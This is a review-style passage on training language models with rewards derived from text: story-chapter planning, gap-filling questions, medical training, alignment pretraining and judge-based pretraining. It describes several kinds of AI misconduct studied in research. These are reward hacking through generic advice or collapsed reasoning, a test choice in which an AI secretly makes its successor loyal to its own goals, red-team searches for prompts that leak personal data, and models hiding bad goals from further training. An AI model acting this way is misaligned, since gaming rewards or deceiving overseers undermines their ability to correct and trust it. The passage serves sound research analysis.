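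The reward is only informative if reasoning about the earlier text helps the model predict what comes next. A case report that lists symptoms and test results before it names the disease meets this condition. The standard risk warnings in a company's annual report don't, because they hardly change from year to year and a model can predict them without reasoning about the company. Tomorrow's share price doesn't either, because it depends mostly on events that today's market report doesn't mention. Careful reasoning would therefore get little more reward than careless reasoning.

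The text also has to be reliable, since the reward treats whatever the author wrote as correct. A model trained on outdated clinical guidelines would learn to reason its way to outdated treatments. Text written after the author has reached a conclusion can also cause problems. A judge may decide a case and then write up only the facts that support the decision. A model could then learn to predict the ruling from that choice of facts, which wouldn't help a lawyer who has to start from the raw evidence.

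Finally, many texts could reasonably continue in several ways. To deal with this, a developer can tell the model roughly what comes next, which researchers have tried on fiction, or give it a list of options, which they have tried on textbooks and web pages.

### Planning the next chapter of a novel

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) trains a model to plan the next chapter of a novel. The model receives a sketch of the whole plot, a summary of the story so far, notes on the three main characters, the full text of the previous chapter and a synopsis of the next chapter that is about 7% as long as the chapter itself. It reasons about this material and then writes a more detailed plan.

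A frozen copy of the starting model scores the plan by predicting the author's real chapter twice, once with the plan and once without it. The measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. The improvement, in percent, is

I = [ 1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without the plan ] × 100

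and the reward rises with it in steps:

| Improvement I | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to just under 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to just under 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

If a plan lowers the perplexity from 12.0 to 11.8, the improvement is 1.67% and its reward is 0.9. The log-probability rises by only log(12.0/11.8), or about 0.017, per token. Over 2,450 tokens, the average length of a training chapter, this adds up to 41, so the plan makes the real chapter about 10^18 times as likely.

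The low first threshold matters at the start of training. The untrained model's plans made the real chapter slightly harder to predict on average (−0.06%), so a stricter threshold would have left many groups of plans without any reward.

The reward resembles RLP's, but it scores a plan on a whole chapter instead of a thought on a single token. Unlike in RLP, the predictor never changes, so the policy can increase its reward only by writing plans that help the predictor more.

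The data came from 30 novels dated 2024 or later, which the models were less likely to have been trained on. Twenty-two of the novels supplied 1,004 training examples, four supplied 162 validation examples, and four supplied 181 test examples. The policy, a version of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, generated 16 plans for each chapter, and GRPO compared them.

Nobody labelled preferences for this training, but it relied on other people's work besides the novels, since the synopses came from SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the plot sketches, story summaries and character notes. Both models are chat models, so the experiment doesn't clearly meet the strictest definition of avoiding human preference data.

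### What readers thought of the chapters

To test the trained model's plans, Gurung and Lapata had the untrained model write chapters from them. People who work in creative writing compared these chapters with three alternatives: chapters written without a plan, chapters written from the untrained model's plans, and chapters by a model trained with SFT on the novels' own chapters. They made 20 comparisons with each alternative, and each comparison took about half an hour. The table shows how often readers preferred the chapter from the trained model's plan overall. The researchers repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model.

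| Alternative | 7B: won | Lost | Tied | 3B: won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 13 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Untrained model's plan | 11 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| SFT on the chapters | 18 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 3 |

The paper describes the trained 7B model as "overwhelmingly preferred" to all three alternatives. That is fair only for the last, SFT, which was a weak opponent because its chapters kept repeating themselves. Only the comparison with the untrained model's plans isolates the effect of training. The result is encouraging but far from settled, because 11 or more wins out of 17 would happen about one time in six even if the two kinds of plan were equally good.

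The correlation between the reward and the readers' choices is better evidence. Across 60 comparisons, readers were more likely to prefer the chapter with the plan when the plan had improved the prediction of the real chapter more (a rank correlation of 0.33). The improvement in prediction is therefore a rough guide to what readers like. The readers did not agree much with each other, though. When three people judged the same 20 pairs, their agreement was 0.21 on overall quality and 0.06 on language, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

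Gurung and Lapata report that the effect was stronger in science fiction and fantasy. The improvement in perplexity does vary by genre:

| Genre | Untrained plans | Trained plans |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 0.68% | 1.68% |
| Fantasy | 0.50% | 1.11% |
| Romance | 0.27% | 0.91% |
| Historical | −0.33% | 0.60% |

The readers' judgements support the claim for science fiction but not for fantasy. The trained 7B model's plans beat having no plan in all five science fiction comparisons. In fantasy they won four and lost four, with two ties. They won two and lost two in romance, and won six and lost two in historical fiction. A book can count towards more than one genre. The five science fiction chapters all came from a single novel, so the difference may be due more to that book than to the genre.

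In early tests, readers almost always preferred the author's real chapter to anything the models wrote, so the researchers dropped that comparison. The method needed people only for evaluation, not for training.

A later paper found a flaw in the reward. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, report that training with it produced repetitive reasoning and generic writing advice, for example that the chapter is interesting. Such advice presumably makes almost any chapter slightly easier to predict. Their repair also measures how much the plan helps to predict a random chapter from another book, and subtracts that:

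reward = I(real chapter) − γ · I(random chapter)

If γ is 1, advice that improves prediction of both the real chapter and the random one by 1% gets a reward of 0, while a plan that improves prediction of the real chapter by 1.5% and the random one by 0.2% gets 1.3. With this reward, the share of distinct words in the final plans rose from 4.6% to 13.6%. So a policy can exploit a reward taken from text, even without a reward model trained on preferences.

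### Gap-filling questions from textbooks and web pages

*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) turns passages into multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 reads a passage, removes several consecutive steps of reasoning and writes wrong alternatives in a similar style. The model being trained sees the passage with the gap and picks an option. The reward is 1 if it picks the removed text and 0 otherwise.

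Lu and colleagues first considered an open-ended version, in which the model writes the missing text and a judge model compares it with the original. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model failed all 16 attempts on over 83% of the mathematics questions. It tended to solve the whole problem from scratch instead of filling the gap. In the multiple-choice version, most questions were too easy with three options, because the model could find the flaws in the wrong answers. With nine options, over 70% of the questions produced a mixture of right and wrong attempts, which GRPO needs.

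How far this counts as reinforcement pretraining depends on the source text. The mathematics tasks come from questions and answers on a forum for competition problems, and the science tasks from questions and answers that other researchers had extracted from textbooks. Most of these questions are unsuitable for ordinary RLVR because their answers are proofs or long explanations, but a person still had to pose each one. Only the cybersecurity tasks come from raw web pages, from which GPT-5 first extracts or summarises a useful passage, so the "correct" option may be in GPT-5's words rather than the original author's.

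The main experiment tested whether the new tasks help a model that has stopped improving on existing ones. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B Instruct on a standard mixture of RLVR tasks until progress stalled, then continued training with and without the new tasks, which covered mathematics, science and programming. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Mathematics (six benchmarks) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
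|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 60.3 |
| 333 steps on existing tasks | 71.7 | 64.4 |
| 156 further steps on existing tasks | 70.4 | 62.9 |
| 270 further steps with the new tasks added | 73.8 | 66.8 |

The last two runs differ in length, but the run on existing tasks was already getting worse. In a test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each run used 1,100 GPU hours. Adding the new tasks raised mathematics scores by 2.7 points and science scores by 3.5, compared with 0.6 and 0.1 for the existing tasks alone. Science gained most from the new tasks, probably because it already had far fewer checkable questions.

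For cybersecurity, the researchers made about 180,000 questions and trained Qwen3 4B Instruct on them for 100 steps. Its average on three benchmarks rose from 74.6% to 79.0%. Most of the gain came from one multiple-choice test of threat intelligence, where accuracy rose from 63.4% to 73.8%. The other two scores rose by 2.3 and 0.7 points. The training questions were also multiple-choice, so practice with the format may explain part of the gain.

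Lu and colleagues compare this with Llama-Primus, an 8-billion-parameter model that other developers had adapted to cybersecurity with continued pretraining and further training. Its best version gained only 1.4 points over the Llama model it started from. The comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference, because the two projects started from different models, and Qwen3 4B scored higher than Llama-Primus before any cybersecurity training. Lu and colleagues don't include a control in which a Qwen model is trained on the same web pages with the ordinary next-token loss.

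### How much ordinary training a model needs first

GRPO can only reinforce correct answers that the model already produces some of the time. When RPT training began, fewer than one group in ten contained a correct prediction, and the novel planner needed a very low first threshold. Continued pretraining, which is ordinary training on a field's text, can improve that starting point, so it may serve more as preparation for reinforcement pretraining than as an alternative to it. Two studies from mid-2026 measure how earlier training affects what reinforcement learning can add. Both use checked answers as the reward, so their results apply only by analogy to rewards taken from text.

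In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and applied RLVR directly to copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RLVR raised accuracy on the school math problems of GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, although some runs from such early copies failed to improve.

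RLVR helped less on the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset, so the researchers tried two remedies. The first was to pretrain a model with 4 billion parameters on the same text. This model was better at mathematics both before and after RLVR, but RLVR improved it no more than it improved the small model. The second was to keep the small model and add 10 billion tokens of text heavy in mathematics and reasoning, which made the gain from RLVR substantially larger. The extra text increased pretraining compute by about a fifth, while the larger model roughly quadrupled it.

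The added text was unusually similar to the test, with over a billion of the extra tokens coming from worked solutions to MATH-style problems. The experiment also had no control model that received 10 billion extra tokens of general text. It is still good evidence that relevant text matters, but the effect might be smaller in a field without a large supply of worked solutions.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They used chess because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. They pretrained models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on sequences of possible moves that served as a chain of thought, and then trained them with GRPO on puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 only if every move in its solution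 was correct.

The share of puzzles solved at the first attempt closely followed the formula

score = f(L) + g(N, T) · ( log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref )

where L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the computation spent on reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference amount. f gives the score at that reference amount, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. If g were 0.05, for example, ten times as much reinforcement learning would add five percentage points. A lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score, and more pretraining tokens predicted a larger g. Pretraining therefore helps twice, by giving reinforcement learning a better start and by making it more productive.

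The best way to divide computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning depends on the budget. When the budget is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieves little with a weak model. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. When the researchers also used their formula to choose the best model size, the share rose from about 20% at the budget where the best model had 50 million parameters to 28% where it had 680 million.

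These figures are for first attempts. When a model had 16 attempts at each puzzle, more pretraining was often a better use of computation than more reinforcement learning, which barely improved the larger models' scores. In mathematics, however, Bansal and colleagues found that RLVR straight after pretraining also raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts. This improvement disappeared when SFT came before RLVR, and all the chess models had been through SFT, so the two results may be compatible.

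Shen, Li and colleagues also pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text. Again, longer pretraining led to higher scores after reinforcement learning and faster improvement during it. They didn't work out how best to divide computation between the two stages for this model, so the percentages apply only to chess. A developer in another field can still follow the same order, training on enough of the field's text first and then using a growing share of any extra computation for reinforcement learning.

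### Practice in medicine, and prospects for law and finance

Lu and colleagues suggest that their method could be useful in law and medicine because both fields have abundant professional writing but few questions with checkable answers. They did not test it in either field, and none of the experiments above covers finance.

Medicine has well-established alternatives to reinforcement pretraining. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, divide the training of medical models into continued pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning. Models train on medical text mainly in the first two. In the reinforcement learning methods they describe, the feedback comes from correct answers to exam-style questions, from reward models and other evaluators, or from preference pairs, but not from predicting medical text. MedFound's developers, for example, continued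 its pretraining on biomedical literature and clinical data, then used DPO to align it with experts' preferences.

*Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a fuller version of this approach from the Chinese company Baichuan. The developers continued pretraining a 32-billion-parameter base model on textbooks, drug databases, clinical guidelines and anonymised patient records. They also inserted "thinking notes" into important passages to connect facts, question a claim or work through a case. The notes resemble the thoughts in RLP, but the model only learns to imitate them.

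The developers used SFT on 2 million examples, about a fifth of them medical, followed by three stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage used questions with definite answers, as in RLVR. In the second, a language model graded open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of things an answer should or shouldn't do. Medical experts chose criteria for a set of example cases and gave each criterion a weight from −10 to 10, and the developers trained another model to write similar rubrics for new cases. In the third stage, the model being trained talked to a simulated patient, and its replies were graded against new rubrics as the conversation developed.

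Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult medical conversations that OpenAI released with doctors' grading criteria. Among the models its developers compared, only GPT-5 did better, with 46.2. Baichuan-M2's training also used grading rubrics, which probably helped.

One test question shows why the developers wanted more than a correct prediction. A junior doctor asks whether to raise a pregnant patient's insulin from 16 to 20 units, because her fasting glucose is near 105 and the guideline recommends stronger treatment above 95. The next sentence of a textbook might well confirm the guideline. Baichuan-M2's answer also recommended a cautious increase, warned about low blood sugar and suggested checks on the baby. Expert criteria can reward those additions directly, but a reward for predicting text does so only if the original text includes them.

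## Whether rewards taken from text can align a model

Rewards taken from text arguably can't align a model on their own. Reinforcement pretraining rewards a model for predicting what comes next in a text, whatever that is. A reward for predicting a textbook favours a helpful warning only where the textbook contains one. Ordinary text includes insults, lies and bad advice as well as their opposites, so a model can get better at predicting it without becoming any more likely to behave as people want.

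### From prediction to conduct

Suppose that in a story a manager asks an engineer to delete a safety log, and the model gives "refused" and "agreed" a probability of 0.3 each. The model then writes a thought about why a careful engineer would refuse, which raises "refused" to 0.6 and lowers "agreed" to 0.1. Under RLP, the thought's reward is log(0.6/0.3), or +0.69, if the engineer refuses, and log(0.1/0.3), or −1.10, if the engineer agrees. If engineers agree in more than about 39% of such stories, the thought's average reward is below zero, which is the reward for a thought that changes nothing.

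RPT favours the more common continuation, so the model would learn to predict any misconception that most writers repeat. RLPT's judge ignores differences in wording but still checks only whether the meaning matches the original text. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* calls this kind of signal a "pseudo-reward" because raw text contains no objective check.

Corpora differ in how much objectionable conduct they contain. RPT's developers trained on solutions to competition problems, which contain hardly any. Tencent's web text fits the argument better, but Li and colleagues masked personal information in it and had an instruction-tuned model assess its quality, so that model had already influenced what the policy would learn to predict.

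The argument is weakest where it moves from prediction to behaviour. Predicting that an angry commenter will swear is different from swearing at a user, and a good model of human behaviour has to include the bad parts. RLP also trains the model only on the tokens of its thoughts, so it doesn't directly train the model to write the swear words. The argument therefore gives little reason to think that these rewards make a model behave worse. But the rewards don't favour better behaviour either, unless the developers choose the text or the grader for that purpose.

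The published experiments can't settle the question, because none of the three papers reports a test of safety or helpfulness. Dong et al., Li et al. and Hatamizadeh et al. measured only prediction, knowledge and reasoning. Hatamizadeh et al. write that RLP's gains persist "under strong alignment", but by alignment they mean SFT on reasoning examples followed by RLVR on mathematics problems. This tests whether better reasoning survives further training in reasoning, not whether the model refuses dangerous requests or admits what it doesn't know.

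Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by applying the same DPO or RLHF to a model with reinforcement pretraining and to one without it, then comparing how the two behave toward users. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

### Choosing the text

The best reply to the argument is that if a model learns the conduct in its training text, developers can give it text that shows the conduct they want. The evidence for this comes from ordinary next-token training, not from reinforcement pretraining.

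Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried an early version of this approach in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. Each model was meant to avoid offensive language, avoid personal information, or write Python code that follows the language's style guide. A program scored every sentence or line of the training text.

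The most successful method was conditional training. It marks each sentence as good or bad according to its score, and the model learns to predict the marks along with the text. The model still learns from the bad sentences, but when it generates text, it starts from the mark for good. This lowered the average toxicity score of the model's writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The model did slightly better than one with ordinary pretraining on a test of understanding passages, but worse on code. Removing low-scoring documents also worked well, but it reduced capability more on two of the three tasks.

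Models did better when the marks started earlier in pretraining. For personal information, the average score (lower is better) was 0.0013 when the marks covered all of pretraining, 0.0018 when they covered the second half and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues also had another language model search for prompts that made the models leak personal information. The model with marks throughout did about as badly after ten rounds as a model with late marks did after one. The search found prompts that worked on every model, and the scores were still getting worse when it ended.

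"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" took its preferences from a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information and a style checker, so nobody labelled text for the experiment. The same programs also scored the trained models' output, and the experiment therefore couldn't detect a model that had learned to write offensive text the classifier misses.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) rewrites harmful text instead of only marking it. One of its prompts turns a passage into a conversation between a parent and a middle-school child. The parent must keep the original ideas, explain why they are sensitive, and say nothing that would be harmful out of context.

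These methods deal mostly with what a model says. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied how a model expects an AI system to act. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, using the ordinary next-token loss, and varied the text about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most of the documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more trained on the web text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems face high-stakes situations and behave badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

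In each test question, the model reads about a situation and chooses between two actions. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI system's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article questions, but none covered the textbook questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action, in percent.

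| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Bad conduct added | 51 | 40 |
| Good conduct added | 9 | 6 |

The training objective was the same in every row, so the results support the claim that the text, rather than better prediction, determines the conduct a model favours. The documents about good conduct had a very large effect, including on the textbook questions. The evidence is weaker for Tice and colleagues' other conclusion, that stories about misaligned AI make models misaligned. Removing the documents about AI helped, but adding a large number of bad examples raised the rate of bad actions by only six points on one set of questions and not at all on the other. A model that answered at random would choose the bad action 50% of the time, so the model with the added bad examples was close to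 guessing.

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, with DPO data built by delta learning as in OLMo 3. When a system prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added good examples. This wasn't a fair comparison of pretraining and DPO, because the safety examples in the later training mainly covered misuse and toxic language, not deception or power-seeking. Oddly, the model trained with added bad examples behaved better after the later training than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because those examples made bad conduct easier to target.

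The documents can be added late in training. When they were added only in a final billion tokens, the rate after SFT and DPO was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. Average accuracy on seven capability benchmarks fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Tice and colleagues call this decrease minimal, but in the model with good examples throughout, accuracy on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%. They trained each model only once, so some of that drop may be due to chance.

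Choosing the better of two described actions is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and models of this size can't carry out more sophisticated misconduct. The study also didn't test whether the effect persists after RLVR. Still, it is good evidence that a modest amount of selected text can change a model's preferences about conduct without any preference labels in pretraining.

No one seems to have tried reinforcement pretraining on such documents. If the documents show AI characters making good decisions, a reward like RLP's should favour reasoning that leads to those decisions. People would still have to decide what counts as a good decision, though in this study they left much of that work to other language models, which wrote the documents.

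### Choosing the grader

Developers can also start from ordinary text without treating its continuation as the correct answer. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin et al., 2026) describes a method from Meta called self-improving pretraining. The policy reads the beginning of a document and writes the next 128 tokens. A judge model then compares candidates for that passage, which can include the original text, a rewrite by a stronger model and up to 16 of the policy's own rollouts. Online DPO trains the policy to prefer the best candidate to the worst. Meta's team chose DPO over GRPO because DPO can learn from text that the policy didn't write.

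Tan and colleagues say that matching the original text is often undesirable because it may be unsafe or false. In effect, they accept the argument against prediction rewards and use a different reward.

The main experiments left out the rewrites and trained a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters for another 2,000 steps. The judge chose among 16 rollouts and the original text for safety, but only among the rollouts for quality and factuality. The factuality judge used the original as a reference and gave a rollout 1 if it had no false statements, 0.5 if it possibly had some and 0 if it definitely did. The researchers then added a quality score to the factuality score.

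For safety training, the researchers picked documents with unsafe content. They left the beginning of each document unsafe and rewarded the model for continuing it safely, so the model is trained to steer away from unsafe material. It couldn't learn this from a corpus with all such material removed. In the results table below, quality is the share of comparisons won against the starting model on ordinary documents, and the last column is the average of eight standard benchmarks.

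| Further training | Quality | Safety | Factuality | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 76.9 | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| Next-token, cleaner text | 49.0 | 77.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 |
| Next-token, unsafe text | 54.5 | 75.5 | – | 47.9 |
| Judge, for quality | 86.3 | – | – | 50.8 |
| Judge, for factuality | 84.0 | – | 57.6 | 50.5 |
| Judge, for safety | 73.6 | 91.1 | – | 49.1 |

More next-token training barely changed safety, even on cleaner text, while training with the judge raised safety by 14 points without lowering the benchmark scores. Improving safety did not improve factuality, or vice versa, so a developer who wants both has to include both in the reward.

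The team also tried removing the judge. When trained to imitate a single rollout of its own, the model collapsed into producing meaningless sequences of words and symbols. It won 2% of the quality comparisons, but the safety tests counted this output as safe. Imitating the rewrites raised safety to about 85 but hardly improved quality. Online DPO that always preferred the rewrite to the model's own rollout reached only 77.7 on safety. Most of the improvement therefore depended on a judge choosing among many rollouts.

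The pattern was different when the team trained the same model from scratch. The safety score was 85.2 with ordinary pretraining, 96.7 with pretraining on rewrites, and 97.5 when a judge chose between a rollout and a rewrite and the model imitated the winner. Nearly all of the safety gain came from the rewrites. Adding the judge mainly improved quality, raising the share of comparisons won from 1.6% to 32.4%.

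The safety score of 85.2 is odd because it is well above the 76.9 of the fully pretrained Llama model, which wrote better text almost every time. The likely reason is that very poor writing is rarely clear enough to be unsafe, so a safety score means little without a measure of quality.

The factuality gain is less certain than the safety gain. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, judged factuality in training and in most of the tests, so the policy may partly have learned to write answers that this model scores highly. TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, needs no judge. Scores on its two versions rose from 22.4 to 27.7 and from 35.9 to 42.5, so some of the improvement is real. The safety score of 91.1 is more convincing because gpt-oss-120b judged safety only in the tests. The training judge was a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that Meta's team had trained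 for the purpose.

All these judges had already been post-trained, so the method needs no new preference labels but doesn't avoid human preference data in the strictest sense.

### Reward hacking

A policy hacks a reward when it earns the reward without doing what the designers wanted. Dong and colleagues claim that RPT "inherently minimizes" this risk because a fixed rule checks each prediction, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. They report no experiment that tests the claim.

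The claim is right about one kind of hacking, because a program that compares the prediction with the text can't score a wrong prediction as correct. But the designers wanted the model to reason, and the program doesn't check the reasoning. In the independent reproduction of RPT, the reasoning shrank to a few templates for completing the immediate phrase while accuracy rose. Whether that counts as hacking depends on the aim. It's harmless if the aim is prediction, but Dong and colleagues also promise "deeper understanding".

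*Reinforcement Pre-Training* contrasts RPT with *Quiet-STaR*, saying that models tend to hack Quiet-STaR's reward by repeating the target token in the thought. This example is strange because the model writes each thought before it sees the target token, so it can only repeat the token by guessing it, and RPT explicitly asks for such guesses. If guessing without reasoning is a shortcut in Quiet-STaR, it is also one in RPT.

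RLP guards against reward hacking by lowering the reward when the model grows more confident in a wrong continuation. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that the lagging copy of the policy also mitigates reward hacking, and that any spurious improvement fades as the copy catches up. In the published algorithm, though, the copy has no effect on what the model learns.

As direct evidence against reward hacking, the researchers read 50 randomly chosen thoughts and found them grammatical, relevant and consistently good. Even if all 50 were good, up to about 6% of all the thoughts could still be bad. The benchmark gains are further evidence against severe hacking, since a model that had learned only to exploit the reward would be unlikely to improve on unrelated exam questions.

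RLPT is the most vulnerable of the three to reward hacking, because a language model judges whether a prediction matches the text. The judge accepts any prediction that matches the beginning of what follows, which might favour short, safe predictions over informative ones. But Li and colleagues report that responses became longer under this rule, so the policy doesn't seem to have exploited it in this way. The judge is also instructed to give only a score, whereas Meta's team had its judges reason first, citing evidence that this makes them more robust.

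The clearest case of a model hacking a text-based reward is still the novel planner that learned to give generic writing advice. No one seems to have tested RPT, RLP or RLPT for similar behaviour. Researchers could do so by tracking the reward and an independent measure of reasoning quality during training, to see whether the reward keeps rising after reasoning quality stops improving.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

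Some people object to using reinforcement learning for alignment at all. *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes reinforcement learning as a contest between a learner and a rater. The learner is trained to get good ratings, so it will find and exploit any behaviour that the rater overrates. A reliable rater would have to be much more capable than the learner, and nobody has such a rater for the most capable model.

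According to the essay, flaws in supervised training data do less damage. If 1% of the examples show bad behaviour, the model should behave badly about 1% of the time, and training does not push it to seek out and exploit the bad examples. The essay therefore recommends pretraining on clearly labelled examples of good and bad conduct. It suggests that this basically solves inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its developers intended.

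That conclusion goes far beyond the evidence. The essay relies on Korbak and colleagues and on *Safety Pretraining*, both of which compare early training with late training. Showing that earlier is better doesn't show that supervised learning is safer. Korbak and colleagues tried two methods from offline reinforcement learning, which reduced bad output only slightly and reduced capability a lot. They also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty after pretraining, but left it out because its results weren't competitive. Reinforcement learning was less effective in those experiments, but that doesn't show it is dangerous.

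The essay also says that models that behave well 90% of the time would be good enough, because several of them could check each other. If their errors were independent, a majority of five would behave well 99% of the time. Copies of one model share their training data and many of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, especially against someone who has found a prompt that makes them all misbehave.

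DPO complicates the contrast. The essay lists it under fine-tuning, apart from reinforcement learning, yet DPO is also prone to over-optimisation.

Those who favour reinforcement learning point out that the model learns from its own output. Li and colleagues argue that this keeps the model closer to its original behaviour and helps it generalise, whereas imitation encourages it to memorise the surface of the text. They cite earlier studies for this but don't test whether it holds for conduct. Tan and colleagues argue that a deployed model has to write whole passages, so it should practise writing them during pretraining, before bad habits set in. Their results are the best evidence on safety in favour of reinforcement learning. When they continued training an existing model, online DPO scored 91.1 and imitating rewrites scored about 85. When they trained a model from scratch, however, imitating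 rewrites did almost as well as the version with a judge.

If the essay is right, developers should put good conduct into the text and keep judges of conduct out of pretraining, because an earlier start gives the learner more time to exploit them, whereas Meta's team would have them bring judges in early. The essay's objection largely doesn't apply to an exact-match reward like RPT's, which the learner can't fool, but that reward doesn't favour good conduct. A reward that does needs a judge that can recognise good conduct, and so far that judge has been a model whose errors the learner might exploit.

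Tice and colleagues suggest getting a model to favour good conduct before reinforcement learning begins, which would partly satisfy both sides. They think such a model may be less likely to pick up a bad goal early on and then hide it to protect it from further training. They leave testing this to future work.
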